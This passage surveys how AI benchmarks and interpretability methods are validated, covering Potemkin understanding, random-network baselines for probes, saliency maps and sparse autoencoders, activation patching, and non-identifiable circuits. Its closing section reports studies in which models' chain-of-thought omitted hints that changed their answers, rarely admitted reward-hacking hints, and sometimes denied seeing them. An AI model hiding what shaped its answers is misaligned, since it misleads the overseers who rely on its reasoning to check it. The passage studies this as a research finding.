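| Measure only that ability | Slips in arithmetic affect the score, so models could give an expression for the scoring program to calculate |
| Choose representative questions | Varied questions, though reworded versions would help |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Does not apply, since the questions were new |
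| Prepare for contamination | Needs a canary string and some private questions |
| Compare models statistically | Reports several runs and their spread |
| Analyse the errors | Missing, although later researchers did it |
| Justify the test's validity | Needs to explain how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general |

Researchers have concluded that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics. Citing it as a test of logical reasoning goes beyond that conclusion.

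Researchers can check such a broader claim by comparing the scores with those on other tests, some of the same ability and some of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 AI benchmarks. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 35.2% of papers compared their benchmark with others of a similar kind.

### Models that define a concept and misapply it

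Many benchmarks use questions from exams written for people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short exam works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch the mistake.

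They call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. Let f be someone's interpretation of a concept, which sorts examples into valid and invalid, and let f\* be the correct one. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

f = f\* on S ⇒ f = f\* everywhere

Suppose a set of questions about a concept is chosen so that a person could answer them all correctly only by understanding the concept. A model has "Potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages, if it answers all of those questions correctly but gets other questions about the concept wrong. An exam built for people is then not a valid test of the model.

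To look for this, the researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to use the concepts by classifying examples, writing their own, and editing examples to fit or not fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't.

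| Task | Published "Potemkin rate" | Wrong answers after a correct definition |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row differs because the researchers doubled the classification error rate so that guessing would score 1. A critical LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that this makes the numbers look bigger. The complaint is fair in that a reader could take 0.55 to mean that models were wrong more than half the time. But the post also halves the other two rates, which the paper had not doubled, and so understates those errors.

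The post's better objection is that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, likewise treats it as common knowledge that someone can get perfect marks in an exam and still lack understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues say no human would give GPT-4o's combination of answers, and they print examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept would not make. But they did not give the tasks to any people, so they have not shown that the pattern is unique to models.

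The results still support a more modest finding, however people would have scored. A correct definition was poor evidence that a model could use the concept, because these models defined nearly every concept correctly but often failed to apply it.

The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and it helped only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model got the next ten questions right, and a model with 95% accuracy would do that only about 60% of the time.

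Another of their tests needs no human answer key. A model writes an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later judges whether what it wrote is an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and the reasoning model o3-mini in under 2%. On a broader test, in which models wrote questions, answered them and marked the answers, o3-mini did worse, with 33% disagreement to GPT-4o's 23%. Mancoridis and colleagues call the broader measure a lower bound on misunderstanding. That seems too strong, because an ambiguous question or an arithmetic slip would also produce a disagreement.

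Their models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later work on related gaps has had mixed results. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests how well models recognise what a character in a story knows or believes, and how well they apply it, for example to predict what the character will do. On one benchmark, a Llama model scored 99.4% on recognition and 27.5% on application. On a second, the gaps ran from −0.8 to 8.5 points, and on a third, a Qwen model was 7.3 points better at application. Changing the prompt narrowed the gap.

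*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) uses many different puzzles on coloured grids, rather than definitions, to test each concept. Gemma4-31B solved 75% of the puzzles about above and below but 44% of those about same and different. Qwen3.5-27B solved 83% of the puzzles about the centre of a figure and 36% of those about same and different. An average over all the concepts would hide these differences.

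## Testing explanations against random networks

Explanations of how a model works need a null baseline, just as scores do. The simplest is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If a method explains this network as convincingly as a trained one, its output is poor evidence of what the trained network learned.

### Saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer uses the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to turn one list of numbers into another, which goes to the next layer. These lists, called activations, are easy to record, but a list of 2,304 numbers means nothing to a reader, so researchers use several tools to interpret it.

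A **saliency map** colours the parts of an input that mattered most to a model's answer. The simplest kind calculates how fast the score S for that answer changes as each pixel x changes, ∂S/∂x. GradCAM and integrated gradients are more elaborate versions.

A **probe** is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. To look for grammar in a language model, a researcher records the activations for thousands of words, labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and trains the probe to predict the labels. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about grammar.

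A **sparse autoencoder** splits the activations into a large number of features, in the hope that each one matches a single concept. It approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is the direction of one feature and each z is the strength of that feature in the current input. A part called the encoder calculates the strengths, and the decoder stores the directions. "Sparse" means that nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. A typical autoencoder in the experiments below has 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at a time. Nobody can label so many by hand, so a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description. The Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet was a feature of this kind.

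### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the brain that seemed to respond.

A scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small cubes, each tested separately. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, pure noise would produce about 130 false alarms. After a correction for the number of tests, no active regions remained. *Go Figure* objects that people often cite the salmon study as proof that brain scans are unreliable, although its message was only that researchers should make this correction. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a count in which 41% of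 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about the problem.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on the language model BERT with random weights. The researchers gave this network 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether the review was positive. Some correlations were statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, and a probe also predicted the reviewer's opinion better than chance.

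Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it isn't due to chance. Random weights scramble the text but still give different words different activations, so the probe itself can learn which patterns go with "awful" and which with "wonderful", using information that was already in the text.

The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure in explanations.

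| Failure | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the seed, data or settings, or comes from many uncorrected tests | Standard statistics |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the network badly | Reporting how badly it fits |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Narrower types of explanation, or more targeted experiments |
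| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read a concept, and the researcher claims that the network computes it | Comparison with random networks |

The random BERT is an example of both the first and last of these failures. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem, and comparing explanations against random networks does not solve it.

### A probe with 85% accuracy

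The proposed test has three steps:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score.
2. Give the network random weights, apply the same method and record the score. Repeat this B times.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of random networks that scored at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual 5% threshold.

Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained network with 85% accuracy, and from random versions of it with 78% accuracy on average. Guessing would get 50%. The effect over chance is 35 points, but random networks produce 28 of those, so the effect over the null is only 7 points. If none of 100 random networks reaches 85%, the p-value is 1/101, or about 1%. If six do, it is about 7%, and the researcher can't rule out that the 7-point gap is due to luck.

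Another way to express the result is as the percentage reduction in errors relative to a baseline. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses such a formula to compare a probe with one trained on shuffled labels. Here the trained network's error rate is 15% and the random networks' is 22%, so the reduction is 1 − 15/22, or about 32%. The same formula gives 70% when the baseline is guessing.

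A company that wants to detect angry customers can quote the 85%, since it doesn't matter where the information comes from. A researcher who says that training taught the network about sentiment has evidence for only the 7-point difference. Training may still have taught it more. The trained network may have replaced the raw word information with something more useful, but a probe that already gets 78% from word information alone has limited room to improve.

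*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three real tests of this kind, each with 100 random networks. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers of the trained BERT did significantly better than probes on random networks.

The trained network passed the third test, which was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random versions kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers the network first uses to represent each word) but had random weights in the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The last trained layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations.

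Comparing a trained network with one whose weights are fully random tests whether training made any difference. If the randomized network keeps the trained embeddings, the comparison instead tests whether the later layers added anything, so a paper needs to specify which null it used.

### Saliency maps that ignored the model

Researchers had compared explanations of trained and random networks long before anyone drew the parallel with the salmon. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps of image classifiers. They replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained a classifier on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a classifier trained on the correct labels.

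Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a reasonable explanation of why a classifier labeled an image "bird", so nobody could have found the fault by looking at the maps.

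Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. With random weights, the maps still showed the shape of the bird because the method multiplies the gradient by the picture, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer correlated with the original. Anyone who ignored the signs would have thought the maps had barely changed.

Later researchers questioned how much a failed check proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the pictures. If a picture contains only one object, a good map of a trained network and a meaningless map of a random one might both outline it. The researchers therefore made pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object in the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for the random one, so it passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency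 maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results can depend on how the weights are randomised.

Passing the check shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and a map can do that while highlighting the wrong regions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes further than this evidence allows. It finds that random weights change its own maps a lot and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

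A more direct test removes the pixels that a map marks as important and measures how far the model's score falls. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 saliency methods this way and found that their ranking depended on what replaced the missing pixels. This happens even in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one pixel has weight 3 and value 1, and another has weight 1 and value 5. Setting the first to zero lowers the total by 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5, so the second looks more important. But if the same amount of noise is added to each pixel instead, the first changes the total three times as much as the second, so the first looks more important.

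### Probes that memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomised the labels and kept the trained network. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same in every sentence. The tags had no linguistic meaning, so a probe could learn them only by memorising the tag for each word.

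They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking it to 10 units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points and more than tripled its selectivity. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

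Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. A linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which suggested that the first layer represents grammar better. But the probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead may only reflect that words are easier to identify from that layer.

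*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a case where selectivity seemed misleading. A new kind of probe that works through a learned prompt scored 74.5% on random tags. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. This objection has merit, because the task requires identifying each word, and the network's activations supply that information. A high score on random tags can therefore result from activations that identify words clearly, as well as from a probe that is good at memorising.

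The control task remains in use despite this dispute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says high selectivity indicates that the network "genuinely encodes" a property, which is a little too confident given the objection. Researchers also adapt the control to test for a particular shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it solve a task when copied across. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by working out a state's position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes still beat the control.

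### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with several random versions, including one with random embeddings and one that kept the trained embeddings. As another control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding.

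A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a description, the researchers marked words in a text and asked the language model whether the marks matched the description. The trained and random models got similar scores in many settings, especially among the larger models. The noise control scored near chance, so the scoring method could detect a complete absence of structure, but it could not reliably distinguish between structure a model had learned and structure already in the text.

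Random layers can preserve that structure. If the activations are a sparse mixture of features, x = Dz, then multiplying them by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the directions change but the same few features stay active. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser. They did not determine which effect explains the results for language models.

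However, Heap and colleagues found that the features differed in kind when they measured whether each one responded to one word or to many. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random models, features mostly responded to one or a few words in every layer. A description such as "the word 'because'" is easy to write and confirm, so simple features can earn high scores.

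Other results suggest the problem is not universal. Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and the gap between trained and random models was wider in Heap and colleagues' smaller models than in their larger ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. This may be because useful chess concepts, such as forks, are less sparse in the data than rare words are in text, which would leave a random network with less structure to pass on from its input.

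### Scores that reward the wrong description

The scoring method can also favour descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets. The test has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Pictures activating the neuron that fit the description | Pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron | Overlap |
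|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The first measure doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second doesn't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only the overlap, the number of pictures that do both divided by the number that do either, identifies the right answer.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks. They took a correct description and either removed half of its positive labels at random or added as many false ones. Either change should lower the score. Only five of 18 measures passed both checks: overlap, the F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The AUC, which Heap and colleagues reported, failed with the added labels. That may be one reason it did not separate trained models from random ones, though neither paper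 tested this.

The choice of test examples also matters. Many researchers take half their examples from the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and half at random. Suppose a feature responds only to flying birds, but its description says "birds". If one text in 1,000 mentions a bird on the ground, 25 random texts will probably include none, so the test won't show that the description is too broad. Correlation passed both checks with purely random examples but failed with the half-and-half mixture.

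### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the features have random directions that never change, and the encoder learns to make use of them.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine which inputs activate a feature, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
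- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts at random and can turn by at most 37 degrees.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on four measures. Reconstruction is how much of the variation in the activations the autoencoder reproduces. Interpretability is how well a language model can use a feature's description to pick out the texts that activate that feature. Probing is how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment. Editing tests whether swapping features changes one fact without changing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

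In the main results, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing. Guessing would score 0.50 on probing, so the fully trained autoencoders were 22 points above chance but only 3 points above the baselines.

These figures come from more than one baseline. The table covers only one autoencoder design on one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B.

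| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Probing, best feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Probing, best five features | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The frozen decoder nearly ties with full training on probing but is 17 points behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder is 6 points behind on probing and ties on editing. Across two designs and three layers from two language models, full training was significantly better in all 30 reconstruction comparisons, 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that the baselines "match" full training. Still, the gaps are small enough that a high score alone is unconvincing.

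The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting within 37 degrees of a given concept. But a direction that starts at right angles to the concept can turn 37 degrees towards it, raising their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) to 0.6, compared with typically about 0.02 for two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The baseline can therefore learn a good deal. Tightening the limit to 18 degrees lowered the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so this freedom does not explain most of the baseline's success. Part of the probing score probably comes from selection, since some of the 73,728 features will predict a concept by luck.

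### Recovering features that are known to exist

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 features of their own, with about 20 active at a time. They set each autoencoder to the correct number of features and level of sparsity. In the more realistic version, some features were common and most were rare. All four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation there, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, so an autoencoder can evidently reproduce activations fairly well using the wrong features.

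The exception was TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. It recovered 43% of the features in the realistic version and 99.9% when all the features were equally common. In the second case, a similar design called BatchTopK, which lets the number vary between inputs, recovered three of the 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

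They nevertheless call TopK's advantage an artefact of the artificial data, because frozen versions of TopK did about as well as the trained one on real activations. This doesn't follow, because by their own argument the measures they used on real activations can't establish whether an autoencoder has found the true features. The near-tie therefore can't show that TopK failed to find them. TopK also did best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. With 20 features active, the average similarity between true and recovered features was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs.

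Defenders of autoencoders can reply that testing features one at a time is unfair, because a concept may be spread over a group of them. Korznikov and colleagues answer that researchers label and manipulate single features, and that even with five features, fully trained autoencoders beat the best baseline by only about 3 to 7 points. But on the layer in the table, the lead grew from about 3 points with one feature to 5 with five, which gives the defenders some support.

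### What a tie with a random baseline proves

If trained and random networks get the same score, the score is no evidence of learned features, but this doesn't prove that the features are meaningless. Similarly, if pupils who skipped a course get the same exam marks as those who attended, the marks are no evidence that the course taught anything, though the pupils who attended may have learned a great deal that the exam did not cover. Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many words each feature responded to. Like Korznikov and colleagues, they present their results as criticism of the measures, not as a verdict on autoencoders.

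A clear win over the random baseline shows that training affected the score, but it doesn't rule out other good explanations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that autoencoders can behave alike without reproducing the same features. A win also doesn't show that the network uses the information a probe finds, since activations can contain facts that play no part in the answer.

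For saliency maps and probes, the comparison takes little compute because the network doesn't need retraining. Autoencoders take more because each baseline needs its own training run, which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one graphics processor. They recommend training all three baselines with the same data and settings as any new design, using several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap on each measure separately.

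## Testing whether an explanation describes the cause

A network can contain information that it never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a tiny example. Their network takes a number x, computes three hidden values and adds them up with weights of 0, 2 and 1:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The network copies its input to its output. A probe could read x perfectly from h₁, but h₁ cannot affect the output because its weight is 0. Real networks also have plenty of room for unused information. MLP layers are one of the two main kinds of layer in a language model, and each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small compresses 3,072 activations into 768 numbers. At least three quarters of the dimensions in those activations therefore have no effect on anything that follows.

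To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see what happens to the output. They are often looking for a circuit, a group of components that together produce a particular behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that describing features one at a time leaves out how they interact across layers.

### Disabling and patching

The simplest intervention disables a component by setting its value to zero. When the input is 1, disabling h₁ or h₂ leaves the output at 1, but disabling h₃ lowers it to 0, so the network needs h₃.

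Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run into another:

1. Run the network on the input 5 and store h₃, which is 5.
2. Run it on the input 1, but replace h₃ with the stored 5.
3. Compare the outputs. The network now returns 5 instead of 1, so h₃ carries the input.

A researcher might run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and copy one component's activity into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model then outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component probably helps retrieve the locations of landmarks.

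Both methods can miss a component that matters. Suppose the toy network also has a backup unit, h₄ = x − h₃, which it adds to the output. Normally h₃ equals x, so the backup is 0. If a researcher disables h₃, the backup rises to x and the output stays the same. If the researcher instead patches 5 into h₃ when the input is 1, the backup becomes −4 and the output is still 1. In both tests h₃ appears to contribute nothing, although it normally supplies the entire output.

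McGrath and colleagues found this kind of compensation in real language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as overdetermination, where several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. In the toy network, a researcher could reveal h₃'s effect by holding the backup at 0 while changing h₃. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which components to hold fixed, and there are far too many combinations to try.

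An intervention can also make an idle component look important by putting the network into a state that no input produces. Setting h₂ to 1 raises the output by 2, but h₂ is 0 for every possible input. Disabling a unit can cause the same problem. If the unit always equals 10 and the next layer subtracts 10, setting it to zero lowers the output by 10, although it carries no information about the input. Setting the unit to its average value instead avoids this error. So does patching the whole unit, because the copied value comes from a real run.

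### The subspace-patching illusion

Features often lie along a direction that combines many activations, so researchers also patch along directions. If a is the list of activations in the run they are changing, a′ the list from the other run and v a direction of length 1, then

patched activations = a + (v·a′ − v·a) v

Subspace activation patching replaces the part of an activation a that lies along a direction v and leaves the rest unchanged. Makelov and colleagues showed that this method can produce the right output for the wrong reason. The table shows the toy network run on an input of 1, with the patch taken from a run on an input of 5.

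| Patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Patching the mixture works as well as patching h₃, even though neither h₁ nor h₂ carries the signal. The two runs differ in h₁, and the patch turns half of that difference into a change in h₂, which affects the output but does not otherwise change. Disabling the mixture lowers the output to 0, which seems to confirm the mistaken conclusion that the mixture carries the input. But if the mixture alone carried the input, disabling h₃ would make no difference, and disabling h₃ also lowers the output to 0.

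Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. In one example, Mary and John go to a shop and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced how the model does this and found no significant contribution from its MLP layers. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find directions that seemed to encode which name came first. They searched one MLP layer and the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads and adds to.

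| Patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% means the preference disappears on average. Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect even though patching the whole layer had none, which is a warning sign. Most of the effect also vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence later layers. The direction in the residual stream passed this check. The same mechanism may explain why researchers can change a fact in a language model by editing a layer that does not seem to store it.

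In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard the results as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many units. When they apply the check to h₃ in the toy network, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ appears to fail the check even though it is the direction that carries the signal.

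That figure depends on a detail of the calculation. The patching formula needs a direction of length 1, but removing the disconnected part of a direction makes it shorter. After rescaling, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. But the misleading mixture then also gives 5, because the toy network's output depends on a single direction and both candidates reduce to it. The check therefore can't distinguish them here, which supports the reply's conclusion for a different reason. Makelov and colleagues also accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden values swaps the roles of h₃ and the mixture. They say that such a rotation in GPT-2 would have to combine separate components.

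The two groups got nearly the same results on GPT-2. In the reply by Wu and colleagues, DAS switched about 70% of answers when applied to the residual stream and 4% when applied to the MLP layer. They read the 4% as a failure to find anything, and add that the preference for the right name can fall by half without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a fall matters because several components usually contribute to an answer, and three like this one would together change it.

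The reply is most convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may not work for any other facts. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, a successful patch along a fitted direction is weak evidence until the direction works on new examples and researchers have compared the patch with patching the whole component.

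### Many explanations that fit equally well

More than one explanation may pass every test, a problem called non-identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of networks have this problem, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. It can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It can also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and return 1 if either is true. An explanation has to establish which steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

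Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by removing the rest of the network and testing what remained. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical steps, for a total of roughly 45,500 explanations. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps and responded the same way to interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

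The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the counts, but only up to about four tasks.

The count of 45,500 is weaker evidence than it looks because a circuit qualified if it could compute XOR by itself, which doesn't show that the complete network relies on it. The 159 matches are stronger evidence because they also passed interventions, although the same algorithm in two places counted as two incompatible explanations. These networks are all tiny, but the last few layers of a larger one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits. For language models, *Certified Circuits* (2026)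 cites evidence that rewording the prompts can noticeably change which circuit a method finds.

Two explanations that predict the same answers are equally useful for predicting answers, but someone who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting neurons needs to know which neurons produce it. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve this problem, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments.

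*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a related weakness in causal abstraction. In this method, a researcher proposes an algorithm and fits an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable, translate the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. The score is the share of these interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

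Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm fits any network perfectly. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer keeps all the information about the input and that the network solves the task. Their experiments dropped the latter assumption by testing language models with random weights, which could not do the task. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, flexible maps still reached 100%, so the computation attributed to the network was happening in the map.

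Causal abstraction can still be useful. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In the paper's small network, the score for one proposed algorithm stayed near 50% even with flexible maps, apparently because the maps were still too simple. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on a fully trained language model, so restricting the map makes the score more informative. But restricting it to linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, which seems to be false for some concepts. Researchers can at least report the score for maps of increasing complexity, as they can for probes.

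### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text needs testing like any other explanation, even though it reads like an account of how the model reached its answer.

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to models' prompts, such as an answer supposedly favoured by an expert. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, the cues regularly influenced the answers but did not appear in the reasoning. Researchers at Anthropic extended the idea in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. Their test works as follows:

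1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. The hint may be a user's opinion, a visual pattern or an answer hidden in the question's metadata.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often its reasoning mentions the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so longer reasoning is not evidence of fuller disclosure. When reinforcement learning trained models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models even denied seeing a hint that had changed their answer.

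Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, most of them newer, with 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models disclosed hints that appealed to consistency least often, at 35.5%. These percentages depend on how the cases are classified, and three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

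A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a user who sees only the answer will often not learn about the hint. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint and "systematically suppress" it, but the figures don't establish that, because a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning.

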